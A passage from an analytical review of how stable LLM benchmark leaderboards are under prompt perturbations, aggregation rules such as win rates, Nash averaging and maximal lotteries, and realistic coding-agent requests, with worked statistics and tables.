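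A model can also be consistent without being accurate. Among the smaller models that Lunardi and colleagues tested, with up to 15 billion parameters, accuracy and consistency had a correlation of −0.51, because some of the weakest models repeated the same wrong answers. Among the larger models, the correlation was 0.79. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also used an existing benchmark of questions about tables, where scores were generally steadier on easier datasets. On its financial questions, however, Llama 3.1 8B had the highest robustness score of all the models but got only 4% of the answers right.

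Ashury-Tahan and colleagues left out closed models because of the cost. *Brittlebench* covers two, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. On average across six benchmarks, the most harmful change to individual words, such as adding typos, lowered their scores by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively, compared with 7.1 to 9.4 points for the open models. Paraphrases did less harm, lowering Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and GPT-5's by 5.7. The closed models were therefore still sensitive to typos despite their high overall accuracy, and Parupudi found that the top-ranked model's score varied the most in the fragility grid.

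Even if models answer more consistently as they master a benchmark, their ranking may not become more stable, because the gaps between their scores also shrink. All nine models scored between 95% and 97% on IMDB, so they could give the same answer on nearly every review after a change in presentation and still swap places.

### Gaps, disturbance and the number of models

How likely two models are to swap places depends on the gap between them and on the disturbance, meaning how far a transformation shifts one model's score relative to the other's. If relative shifts follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation s, a gap of g reverses with probability

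1 − Φ(g/s)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. A gap equal to s has about a 16% chance of reversing, and a gap twice as large has about a 2% chance.

Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, measured these quantities when different people judged the answers. In the MultiPref dataset, two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons between two models' answers. Even when both groups were internally unanimous, they chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. Yet the two groups' judgements produced the same ranking of the six models, because most of the disagreements cancelled out. Switching groups changed a model's win rate by only about two points, and the relative shift between two models had a standard deviation of 2.6 points.

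With a disturbance of that size, two models must be about 4.3 points apart for the chance that they swap places to fall to 5%. The smallest gap in the ranking was 0.8 points, which gives a 38% chance of a swap. When Jha resampled the comparisons and recomputed both rankings, at least one model changed place in 28% of the samples, so an unchanged order was the most likely result but not a certain one.

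Jha then estimated the effect of the same disturbance on larger leaderboards, with models spread evenly across the same range of about 20 points. The last column below gives the average tau under these assumptions.

| Models | Gap between neighbours, in points | Chance that at least one model moves | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 28% | 0.96 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 86% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 1.1 | 99.97% | 0.86 |
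| 30 | 0.7 | about 100% | 0.84 |
| 50 | 0.4 | about 100% | 0.83 |

In a ranking of twenty models, at least two will almost certainly change places, but about 93% of pairs keep their order. Adding models within the same range of scores creates more neighbours close enough to swap, but most pairs are not neighbours. Two studies can therefore both be right when one reports that a transformation nearly always changes the ranking and the other reports that the ranking is largely stable.

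Jha trusts the estimates for larger leaderboards because the estimate for six models matches the 28% from resampling, but that match depends on assuming equal gaps of four points. The real gaps were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5. With these, the formula gives about a 60% chance that at least one pair swaps, and the smallest gap alone gives 38%. Resampling the comparisons must therefore measure something other than the effect of hiring a new group of annotators. As Jha also says, the table probably understates the risk, because real models cluster more tightly than evenly spaced ones.

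Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, found a similar relation when the models changed but the tasks stayed the same. They ranked small models trained on 25 different datasets and checked whether larger models trained on the same datasets ranked in the same order. For each benchmark, they divided the spread of scores between models by the noise, measured as the variation in a model's score near the end of its training. This ratio correlated at 0.79 with the share of dataset pairs that kept their order. Neither the spread nor the noise predicted that share well by itself, since a ranking is reliable only when the differences between models are large relative to the noise.

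### The top of a large leaderboard

People often consult a leaderboard to find the best model, but a broadly stable order may help them least at the top. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) re-ranked more than 4,000 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on six benchmarks. They kept the tasks and the models' answers but replaced the average score with a statistical estimate of general ability that adjusts for influences such as who submitted a model and how they tuned it.

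The old and new rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 and a tau of 0.66, so about 17% of pairs changed order. About 90% of the models in the top 10% stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% remained in the top 1%. Many of the entries were modified or merged versions of the same few base models, so the leaders probably had very similar scores.

Hardy and colleagues conclude that the top positions are highly sensitive to noise. Some of the reshuffling may instead occur because their estimate excludes skills specific to one benchmark, such as mathematics. Some submitters may also train better models, and a buyer would want a ranking to reflect that. A model could therefore drop out of the top 1% even if it didn't get there by luck. Under either explanation, the original leaderboard was much better for shortlisting strong models than for identifying the best one.

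### How far the two camps agree

Many of the apparent conflicts arise because papers report the same kind of result at different levels of detail. In *Brittlebench*, a single change reordered the six open models in 63% of cases, but this counts even a swap between two neighbours as a reordering. For mild changes, such as splitting words or adding spaces around punctuation, the average Spearman correlation with the original order was 0.87 to 0.91. Swapping two separate pairs of neighbours among six models gives 0.89. Papers also describe similar correlations differently. Lunardi and colleagues call an order with a tau above 0.9 relatively stable, while Kostić and colleagues call leaderboards with taus between 0.87 and 0.93 brittle.

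Swaps between near-tied models can't fully explain some results. When *Brittlebench* put quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt, the correlation fell to between 0.63 and 0.67. Even if all six models had swapped with a neighbour, it would have been 0.83, so some models must have moved further. Parupudi's average tau of 0.42 is also too low for near-ties alone to explain. For example, replacing letters with digits put qwen3-14b ahead of gemma4-31b, which had led by eight points.

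The two camps therefore largely agree about close scores, and neither gives good reason to trust them. Their evidence on paraphrasing is also compatible, since it usually preserves wide gaps between models. They disagree mainly about changes of format and scoring method, which can alter scores far more than paraphrasing does. Defenders can attribute many of the resulting changes in order to poor marking, but a leaderboard that uses such marking will still rank models in the wrong order.

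## The case for building invariance into the scoring rule

The dispute over wording and format is mostly about whether models would get the same scores if researchers ran the test differently. A more mathematical group of researchers objects to how benchmark suites combine those scores. Even if every model's answers stayed the same, the ranking could depend on which tasks the designers happened to duplicate, label badly or score on a wider scale. These researchers argue that a better aggregation rule can and should prevent this. Such a rule can't help when a change of format alters the answers themselves, because it is applied only after the harness has scored them.

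### Tasks as voters

Much of this work borrows from social choice theory, the mathematics of voting. Each task is treated as a voter that ranks the candidates, which are the models, and the aggregation rule is the electoral system. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes cardinal suites, which average the scores, from ordinal suites, which use only the order of the models on each task. HELM, a large suite for language models, is ordinal because it ranks models by win rate, the chance that a model beats a randomly chosen opponent on a randomly chosen task.

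In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no voting system based on rankings can meet a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. In Zhang and Hardt's version for benchmarks, a suite has at least three tasks and at least three models, and no ordinal rule can satisfy all of these:

- No single task's order always prevails, whatever the other tasks show.
- If every task puts one model above another, the final ranking does too.
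- The final order of two models depends only on how each task orders those two. This condition is the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- The rule works for every possible combination of task rankings.

Win rates fail the third condition. Zhang and Hardt show this by comparing three models, here called P, Q and R, on nine tasks and then adding a fourth, S.

| Number of tasks | Order of three models | Order with S added |
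|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S arrives, P beats Q on six tasks and R on four, which makes ten wins. Q also has ten, three over P and seven over R, while R has seven. Their formula counts each model among its own opponents, so the win rates are 10/27, 10/27 and 7/27. Adding S doesn't change the order of the other three on any task. But P beats S on only six tasks, while Q beats it on all nine, so P's win rate becomes 16/36 and Q's becomes 19/36. (The paper prints 17/36 for P, which doesn't affect the order.)

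S only breaks a tie in this example, but with one more task of the first type, it would reverse the order. P would lead Q by 12 wins to 11 without S and trail by 19 to 21 with it. Adding S puts Q first even though S is worse than Q on every task. A developer could exploit this by submitting weaker versions of its own model.

### How much the theorem rules out

*Beyond Arrow* replies that real benchmarks don't produce every possible combination of rankings, so the fourth condition is too strong. Its voters are metrics instead of tasks. For each MMLU subject, it ranks models by several measures of accuracy, by running time and by length of answer. It then uses pairwise majority, which puts one model above another if more voters rank it higher. Adding a third model can't change that comparison, because it depends only on how the voters rank the first two.

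The weakness of pairwise majority is that it can produce a cycle. In the nine-task example, P beats Q on six tasks, Q beats R on seven, and R beats P on five. Cycles can't occur if the metrics' rankings are structured in certain ways. With an odd number of metrics, it is enough that the models fit on a line, perhaps from small to large, where each metric has a best point and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side. It is also enough that any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

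Across many combinations of models, metrics and MMLU subjects, pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking 94% of the time, compared with 67% for random rankings. The figure was 100% with three measures of accuracy and 81% with one measure of accuracy plus running time and length. Most of these comparisons involved only three to five models, and larger sets less often had the required structure, so a leaderboard with dozens of models may do worse. On OpenML, a collection of machine-learning datasets, the ranking was consistent for only 40 of 80 datasets.

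The same MMLU results show how easily a ranking based on average rank can change when a model is added. In 44 of the 57 subjects, *Beyond Arrow* found a model whose addition reordered models near the top. In high-school world history, adding Llama-2 to fifteen models dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth, although Llama-2 was less accurate than all fifteen. Llama-2 ran faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude 3 Opus by one place on speed and left GPT-3.5 where it was. A sound ordinal ranking is therefore still possible despite Arrow's theorem, but an evaluator has to check whether the individual rankings agree enough to support one.

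### The trade-off between diversity and stability

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages and doesn't measure how serious the problem is, so Zhang and Hardt defined two quantities. The first, diversity, is 1 − W, where W is Kendall's measure of agreement among many rankings. Diversity is 0 when every task ranks the models identically and near 1 when the task rankings are unrelated.

Sensitivity is the furthest the final ranking can move under changes they consider irrelevant. For ordinal suites, they add lower-ranked models to a comparison of the top fifth. For cardinal suites, they replace some of each task's labels with random ones and search for the mixture of noise levels that disturbs the ranking most. They measure the movement as a tau distance, where 0 means the order is unchanged. They also record the largest move by any one model, as a share of the places it could have moved.

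Across seven cardinal suites, diversity and sensitivity had a correlation of 0.96 when measured by tau and 0.77 when measured by the largest move. The correlations were weaker for eleven ordinal suites, at 0.61 and 0.50, perhaps partly because Zhang and Hardt had to estimate some missing results. The table gives three of the cardinal suites and converts their tau distance to the usual coefficient. OpenLLM is a version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, and GLUE and SuperGLUE are older tests of language understanding.

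| Suite | Diversity | Tau distance | Tau coefficient | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLM (6 tasks, 100 models) | 0.82 | 0.54 | −0.08 | 0.86, or about 85 places |
| GLUE (9 tasks, 87 models) | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.72, or about 62 places |
| SuperGLUE (8 tasks, 28 models) | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.76 | 0.33, or about 9 places |

On OpenLLM, the worst mixture of noise produced an order essentially unrelated to the original. Zhang and Hardt attribute the difference between the suites to OpenLLM's more varied tasks and its looser entry requirements. Their selection of models probably contributed too. They kept every model on the other two leaderboards but only the top 100 of OpenLLM's thousands, and models of similar ability are easier to reorder.

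These are worst cases, found by a search that could randomise 99% or more of a task's labels, which almost deletes the task. When at least half of every task's labels had to stay intact, OpenLLM's distance fell to 0.13, though one model could still move about 45 places. Some of the ordinal results are also smaller than they look. On the automatic aesthetics tests of HEIM, a suite for image generators, the distance reached 0.4 and the largest move 0.5, but these scores cover only the top fifth of 26 models, or about five. Four of the ten pairs among those five changed order, and no model moved more than two places.

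### Copies, noise and scale all change the weights

The formula for label noise shows what the change does to an average. Let sᵢⱼ be model i's score on task j, αⱼ the share of that task's labels left intact, and pⱼ the score that any model gets on randomly labelled items. Model i's new total is

Σⱼ [αⱼsᵢⱼ + (1 − αⱼ)pⱼ] = Σⱼ αⱼsᵢⱼ + Σⱼ (1 − αⱼ)pⱼ

The last sum is the same for every model, so it can't affect their order. The rest is a weighted total in which task j has weight αⱼ. Randomising half of a task's labels therefore halves its weight, adding a second copy of the task doubles it, and stretching the task's scores over a scale three times as wide triples it.

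In the earlier example, model A scored 90 on coding and 60 on translation, while model B scored 70 and 78. If half of the coding labels become random, A's 20-point lead on coding shrinks to 10, which is less than its 18-point deficit on translation, so B wins. Adding a second copy of the translation task had the same effect, because in both cases translation counts twice as much as coding.

Zhang and Hardt regard label noise as irrelevant because it leaves the models in the same order on the noisy task. But noise also shrinks the gaps between models, so a designer who chose an average because the size of those gaps matters wouldn't consider it irrelevant. Ordinary labelling errors should also have much smaller effects than the worst cases suggest. If 10% of a task's labels are random, its weight falls by only 10%. Adding a model is a better example of an irrelevant change, because it alters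 nothing about the models already there.

When scores are averaged, this trade-off is almost unavoidable. If model A is to stay ahead of model B under every set of positive weights, A must score at least as well as B on every task. Otherwise, putting enough weight on a task where B leads would put B ahead overall. A ranking that no reweighting can change can therefore order two models only when no tasks disagree about which is better.

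The correlation of 0.96 still adds some information, because no single set of weights can exploit every disagreement at once, so sensitivity could have followed diversity less closely. But a better choice of tasks couldn't remove the sensitivity unless the tasks all gave the same answer. Ordinal suites have more room to avoid this sensitivity. Zhang and Hardt tested only win rates, and under pairwise majority, adding models can't reorder an existing pair.

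### How much current benchmarks overlap

Checking a benchmark suite for literal copies is not enough, because different benchmarks measure overlapping skills. The research group Epoch AI compared how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. Rankings are therefore almost as similar across categories as within them, and a suite that averages many benchmarks counts much of the same general ability repeatedly.

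If scores are roughly normally distributed, two benchmarks with a correlation of 0.73 still put nearly a quarter of model pairs in opposite orders. The correlation also depends on which models the benchmarks cover. Epoch AI points out that results for one of its benchmarks run from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, and models that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test. Agreement may be lower among models released at about the same time, which are the ones a buyer would normally compare.

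When a suite contains several similar tasks, whatever they have in common gets extra weight in the overall score. A suite with eight coding tasks and two translation tasks, for example, favours models that are good at coding over models that are good at translation, whether or not its designers intended that. The extra weight matters little when all the tasks rank the models similarly, and is most likely to change the overall ranking when the similar tasks rank them differently from the rest of the suite.

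### Nash averaging

Balduzzi and colleagues proposed to remove this hidden weighting automatically. As well as redundancy invariance, they wanted a rule that responds only slightly to small changes in the data and agrees with intuition in simple cases. Their rule, Nash averaging, sets the weights by solving a game. For agents that compete directly, as in chess or Go, it works as follows:

1. Convert each agent's probability p of beating each other agent into log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). An even match gives 0, and a favourite has a positive value.
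2. Imagine two players who each choose an agent, or a random mixture of agents. Each player tries to choose a mixture that beats the other's.
3. Find a mixture that no other mixture beats on average. This is a Nash equilibrium. If there are several, take the one that spreads its weight most evenly, which is the one with maximum entropy.
4. Rate each agent by its average log-odds against that mixture.

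In their example, three agents behave like rock, paper and scissors. Each beats one of the others about 99% of the time (log-odds of 4.6) and loses to the third equally often. Each agent's average log-odds are 0, so they tie. Adding an exact copy of paper raises scissors' average to 1.15, because scissors beats paper, and lowers rock's to −1.15. Scissors then appears to be the best agent, although it has not improved.

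Nash averaging gives rock, paper and scissors a third of the weight each. If the data includes a second copy of paper, any split of paper's third between the two copies is still an equilibrium. The maximum-entropy rule splits it equally, so each copy gets 1/6 and rock and scissors keep 1/3 each. All four agents then have a rating of 0, and adding the copy doesn't change the ratings.

When Nash averaging scores models on tasks instead of against opponents, one player chooses models to get a high score and the other chooses tasks to keep the score low. In the coding and translation example, the equilibrium puts about 47% of the weight on coding and 53% on translation, which gives both A and B 74.2 points. A copy of the translation task would share the 53% with the original, so the models would still tie. Nash averaging avoids the reversal that the copy causes under a plain average, but only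 because it scores the two models equally.

Their main theorem covers the three properties they asked for. Exact copies have no effect. If the data change by at most ε, a mixture that was unbeatable before can lose by at most ε on average. In a purely circular contest, all agents get equal weight. In a contest where ratings alone explain every result, the best agent gets all the weight, or shares it with any agents that tie.

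The second property is weaker than it may sound, because a tiny difference in the data can make the weights and ratings jump. Balduzzi and colleagues take three agents that beat one another in a circle and gradually add an order in which the first is best and the third worst. While the added part is no more than half as strong as the circle, Nash averaging rates all three at 0. Just beyond that point, the first agent beats both of the others and receives all the weight. The second agent's rating drops from 0 to about −1.5, so its chance of beating the reference mixture falls from 50% to 18%.

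Balduzzi and colleagues also applied the method to 20 agents, including a human baseline, on 54 Atari games, after rescaling each game's scores to run from 0 to 1. Humans tied for first place with the best AI agents of the time. The researchers took this as a sign that the reported superhuman results came from a collection of games skewed towards those AI agents were good at.

The tie is weaker evidence than it seems. In any equilibrium, all the agents that receive weight must have equal ratings, since otherwise the player choosing agents would drop the worse ones. The tie therefore shows that humans were hard to replace on at least some combination of games, not that they played as well as the best agents across the whole collection. The solver also didn't ensure that the equilibrium it found was the maximum-entropy one.

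### Deviation ratings

Nash averaging works only for two sides with exactly opposed interests. On the Chatbot Arena leaderboard, people compare two models' answers to a prompt, so each comparison has three elements rather than two. Anyone can raise a model's rating by repeatedly submitting the kind of prompt it handles well. *Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extended redundancy invariance to games with any number of players and any payoffs.

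Their method starts from a joint plan, which gives a probability to every combination of the players' choices. In an equilibrium plan, no player would gain on average by ignoring the plan and always making the same choice. Each choice's rating is the average gain from switching to it in this way, so ratings are zero or negative. The algorithm finds the equilibrium plan that minimizes the largest gain, fixes the ratings of the choices that reach this value, and repeats this for the rest. A copied choice only repeats a condition that the plan already had to meet, so it can't change any rating. In games with two directly opposed players, the ratings differ from those of Nash averaging only by a constant.

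Marris and colleagues tested this on LiveBench, a suite of 18 language-model tasks, using results from August 2024. In their game, two players each chose a model and a third chose a task. Each model player received the difference between its model's score and the other's, and the task player received the size of that difference. This gives weight to tasks that separate models, unlike Nash averaging, which favours tasks on which models do badly. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o tied for first, each with a different strength, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini.

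Marris and colleagues see the tie as a fair description of models with different strengths, because the data don't show which strength matters most. A model that was best on every task would still rank first. This is reasonable for a general leaderboard, but a buyer would still have to choose among four models. A rule that favours tasks on which models differ might also make the ranking depend more on the test's format, because Parupudi found that the most discriminating questions were more likely than average to be fragile.

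### When copies should count

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023) object in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* that if a rule ignores copies of a task, evaluators lose a way to give important tasks more weight. For example, a company that mostly needs code might deliberately include several coding tasks to make coding count for more, and Nash averaging would remove that extra weight.

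Nash averaging can also discard most of the evidence. When Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight agents on 54 Atari games, only four games received any weight, and four agents tied for first. They then added a human baseline and an agent that acts at random. Four games again received weight, but only one was from the original four, and the human baseline replaced one of the four leaders. Adding new competitors can therefore change the results, even though adding exact copies does not.

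AgentBench tests language models in eight environments, such as web shopping and database work. Nash averaging gave weight to only two of them, with 86.5% on web shopping, the only environment in which GPT-4 didn't come first. Under this weighting, GPT-4 tied with GPT-3.5-turbo. Few people choosing a general-purpose agent would consider the two models equal, since GPT-4 came first in the other seven environments.

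Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledged several of these limits. They warned that Nash averaging takes control away from the user, who may have good reason to disagree with its weights, and that its adversarial approach doesn't suit every purpose. Those weights also depend on which agents are compared, so the method can't distinguish between two tasks on which all of those agents perform alike.

Lanctot and colleagues prefer voting rules that ignore copies of models but count every task. They favour maximal lotteries, which come from a game like the one in Nash averaging, with vote margins in place of log-odds. The margin is the number of tasks on which one model beats another, minus the number on which it loses. In Zhang and Hardt's example, P's margin over Q is 3, Q's over R is 5, and R's over P is 1. The unbeatable mixture gives P 5/9 of the weight, R 3/9 and Q 1/9. When S joins, it loses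 to this mixture on average, so it gets no weight and no longer affects the other three.

The table compares the rules, where "rescaled" means that a task's scores change but the order of the models on it doesn't.

| Rule | Copied task | Copied model | Rescaled task | Source of task weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Can change the ranking | No effect | Can change the ranking | Evaluator |
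| Win rate | Can change the ranking | Can change the ranking | No effect | Evaluator |
| Nash averaging | No effect | No effect | Can change the ranking | The game's equilibrium |
| Maximal lotteries | Can change the ranking | No effect | No effect | Evaluator |

Voting rules don't need scores to be comparable across tasks. This matters because Nash averaging on raw Atari scores would put all its weight on the skiing game, where scores are below −10,000. But voting rules ignore the size of each win, so a model that is slightly better on five tasks and far worse on four beats its rival by five votes to four.

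### Near-copies

An evaluator could keep control of the weights and still limit the effect of copies by assigning each skill a weight and splitting that weight among the tasks that test the skill. Someone then has to decide which tasks test the same skill. Exact copies are easy to find, but real suites mostly contain tasks that partly overlap. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, point out that invariance to exact copies guarantees nothing once a copy is even slightly noisy.

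This method places tasks in a space where similar tasks lie close together and draws a ball of fixed radius around each. Every point inside a ball adds to the weight of the task at its centre, and a point inside several balls is split equally among their tasks. For example, if the space is a line and each ball reaches one unit to either side, tasks at positions 0 and 10 get half the weight each. If a third task is added at 10.2, its ball mostly overlaps the one around 10, and the weights become about 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26. A plain average would give each task a third. As the third task moves closer to the second, the weights approach 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, so they don't jump when a near-copy becomes an exact one.

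Berriaud and Wattenhofer let the evaluator choose how to measure the similarity between two tasks. One option is the correlation between models' scores on them, but Epoch AI's results suggest that this changes with the set of models. Measuring similarity by subject matter would give different distances and therefore different weights. The evaluator also has to choose the radius. The method replaces many decisions about weights with one general decision about similarity. That decision is easier to state openly and apply to new tasks, but it can still favour some models over others.

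Invariance to copies also doesn't guarantee an accurate ranking in practice. Elo, the chess rating system, lacks it. In an example from Lanctot and colleagues (2023), agent A beats agent C 90% of the time, but Elo predicts only 63% after they add copies of a third agent to make ten in all. Yet Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, found Elo consistently reliable when they compared how quickly ranking methods, including Nash averaging, approached the correct order as results came in. Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for the ranking that disagrees least with the individual results, did about as well as Elo on simulated data and clearly better on Atari. The simulated task rankings were all noisy versions of one true order, with no cluster of similar tasks favoring a different order, so a method that ignores copies had little advantage in that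 part of the comparison.

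## The case for matching deployment conditions instead

A company choosing a coding assistant wants to know how well it will work for its own programmers, with the requests they write and the software they use. Evaluators who prioritize matching those conditions therefore don't expect a ranking to stay the same when the conditions change. If model A does better with detailed instructions and model B with short ones, a buyer needs to know that, and a test that always ranked them the same way wouldn't show it.

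On the fidelity view, a change of conditions is worth measuring only when real users differ in that way. Replacing the option letters with digits put a different model first in Parupudi's grid, but hardly anyone uses a chat model by sending it four numbered options and reading one character of the reply. A benchmark's original wording has to meet the same standard, because it is also just one set of conditions, and few users may write like that.

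### How real requests differ from benchmark tasks

Coding agents, models that can run commands and edit files by themselves, are the best-documented example. Developers usually compare them on the SWE-bench family of benchmarks. Each task gives the agent a software project and the text of an issue reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The agent changes the code, and the benchmark runs tests to check whether the change works. People write these issue reports for strangers who maintain the project, so the reports tend to be long and thorough.

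*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,229 of these problem statements with 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. The statements came from SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks professional developers have checked, and from the harder SWE-bench Pro. The requests came from SWE-chat, a public collection of recorded sessions. GPT-5.4 sorted the contents of each text into categories from GitHub's own issue templates. The categories for a bug are the failure, the desired behaviour, the steps to reproduce the failure, the computing environment, and anything else, such as a link. The categories for a new feature are the feature, its motivation, and anything else.

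In 88% of the real requests, the developer described only the failure or the feature, sometimes adding a link or something similar. Only 7% of the benchmark statements contained so little information. The table shows how often each other kind of information appeared.

| Information | Real requests | Benchmark statements |
|---|---|---|
| Desired behaviour (bugs) | 5.4% | 73.5% |
| Steps to reproduce (bugs) | 8.9% | 66.9% |
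| Environment (bugs) | 3.3% | 25.9% |
| Motivation (features) | 8.9% | 96.1% |

The style differed as well. About 87% of the real requests were casual, while 94% of the benchmark statements were formal.

To find out how much these differences matter, Kim and colleagues made several versions of each task. They sorted the sentences of each benchmark statement into the categories without rewriting them, so they could drop one kind of information and leave the rest intact. Separately, GPT-5.4 rewrote the text in a casual style but kept code, error messages and file paths unchanged. The method required statements that contained every kind of information, and only 302 did. Adding details of the test environment to another 101 brought the total to 403. A second model then checked the results, and 22 tasks failed.

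That left 381 task families, 192 for bugs and 189 for features. All versions in a family share the same project, tests and known correct patch, so a difference in score between versions can't come from harder code. For the main experiment, Kim and colleagues took one casual version from each family. About three-quarters described only the failure or the feature, and the rest included more information, in line with the proportions in SWE-chat. One request was only for a "skip-checks" option on a command in Django, a toolkit for building websites.

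### Did the ranking really change?

Seven models attempted all 381 tasks three times with the original statements and three times with the realistic requests. They all used the same simple scaffold, which let them work only by typing commands. The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the standard deviation across the three runs.

| Model | Original statements | Realistic requests | Change |
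|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9 ± 0.6 | 45.9 ± 2.0 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1 ± 0.5 | 43.5 ± 0.8 | −6.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7 ± 1.7 | 41.6 ± 0.9 | −8.0 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1 ± 1.2 | 44.0 ± 1.0 | −5.1 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4 ± 1.4 | 40.7 ± 1.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1 ± 1.1 | 36.7 ± 2.9 | −5.4 |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1 ± 0.5 | 30.1 ± 1.7 | −4.0 |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second by overtaking Qwen3.7 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other 19 of the 21 pairs kept their order, so tau between the two rankings is 17/21, or 0.81.

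Whether the two reversals are real depends on how much scores vary between runs. If two models' scores have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ over three runs, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√((s₁² + s₂²)/3)

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be due to chance. With only three runs per model, even a slightly larger difference is weak evidence.

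| Lead of MiMo V2.5 Pro, with standard error | Original statements | Realistic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Over Qwen3.7 Plus | −1.0 ± 0.8 | +0.5 ± 0.7 |
| Over DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.6 ± 1.2 | +2.4 ± 0.8 |

MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus were about level on both the original statements and the realistic requests, so their reversal could easily be noise. The evidence is better for the other reversal, in which MiMo V2.5 Pro was level with DeepSeek V4 Flash on the original statements but three standard errors ahead on the realistic requests. The realistic requests separated these two models but didn't overturn a clear lead.

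Kim and colleagues nevertheless emphasise the first reversal. They report that the gap between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus shifted by 3.7 points, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 7.3, whereas the gap between the averages in the table shifts by only 1.5. The larger figure comes from counting a task as solved if a model solved it in at least two of its three runs. They also selected this pair from 21, and about one pair in 21 would pass a 5% significance test by chance even if no gap had truly shifted.

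The reversal also doesn't appear in either half of the benchmark, bugs or features. MiMo V2.5 Pro was slightly ahead on bugs under both conditions, and Qwen3.7 Plus was ahead on features under both. The overall order switched only because MiMo's lead on bugs grew and Qwen's lead on features shrank. On features alone, all seven models kept their places.

Kim and colleagues argue that the original leaderboard would have led buyers to choose Qwen3.7 Plus, which cost about two and a half times as much per task as MiMo V2.5 Pro without being measurably better on realistic requests. But a buyer who accounted for run-to-run variation would have seen a near-tie on the original statements too, and could have picked the cheaper model without a new benchmark. The realistic requests made more difference at the top of the ranking, where DeepSeek V4 Pro's lead over MiMo V2.5 Pro fell from 4.8 points to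 1.9, with a standard error of 1.3.

### Changing the style and changing the information

The realistic requests differ from the originals in both style and content, so Kim and colleagues tested the effects of style and content separately on four of the models. The table shows the results for bugs. The requests behind the second column of scores give the same information as those behind the first, but in a casual style. Those behind the next two columns are also casual but leave information out.

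| Model | Original | All information, casual | Failure and desired behaviour | Failure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 59.4 | 57.8 | 56.6 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | 56.4 | 52.8 | 45.3 |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 54.9 | 55.7 | 55.4 | 46.5 |
| MiMo V2.5 | 54.5 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 45.7 |

Style made little difference. On bugs, the average change was zero and the four models kept their order. On features, scores fell by 1.8 points on average, and the only two models to swap places had been 0.2 points apart. None of the eight changes was statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on features, for example, the 95% interval ran from a loss of 8.8 points to a gain of 3.6.

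Information mattered more, but only some kinds did. Leaving out the reproduction steps, the environment and the additional information together lowered scores by 1.8 points on average. Leaving out the desired behaviour as well lowered them by a further 8.0 points, a significant drop for all four models. Length alone did not make requests better. Scores were 3.8 to 6.1 points higher when the request described the failure and the desired behaviour than when it described the failure and gave additional information.

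These two kinds of change call for different standards. A change of style preserves meaning, because the casual version describes the same problem and the same patch solves it. Ideally, then, a model's score should stay the same. If it scores lower on casual requests, either the model has a weakness or the rewriting damaged the task.

Removing information from a task description changes the task. Suppose a user writes only that a program crashes on empty input. The agent could make the program return an empty result or show a clear error message, and the benchmark's tests may accept only one. If the user has stated the desired behaviour, the agent only has to implement it. Otherwise, the agent first has to work out what the user wants, perhaps from how the project handles similar cases. A lower score on the second task doesn't mean the test is flawed, because the task is harder and programmers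 give their agents such tasks all the time.

The lower score mixes skill with luck, though. If nothing in the project shows what the user wants, even the best agent can only guess. This may be fairly common in the tasks from SWE-bench Pro, whose original text lists the behaviour that the tests check. Removing the description of the desired behaviour probably removes much of that list, while the tests still check for the same behaviour.

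A buyer can learn something useful from a ranking that changes when information is removed. On features, DeepSeek V4 Flash came second of the four models when the request was casual but complete. When the request named only the feature, it came last, 3.2 points behind MiMo V2.5 Pro, a gap of more than three standard errors. Leaving out the motivation lowered DeepSeek V4 Flash's score by 7.1 points and the other three models' scores by between 1.8 and 2.8. A team that rarely explains why it wants a feature therefore has a reason to prefer MiMo V2.5 Pro, which it would not see in an average over both kinds of request.

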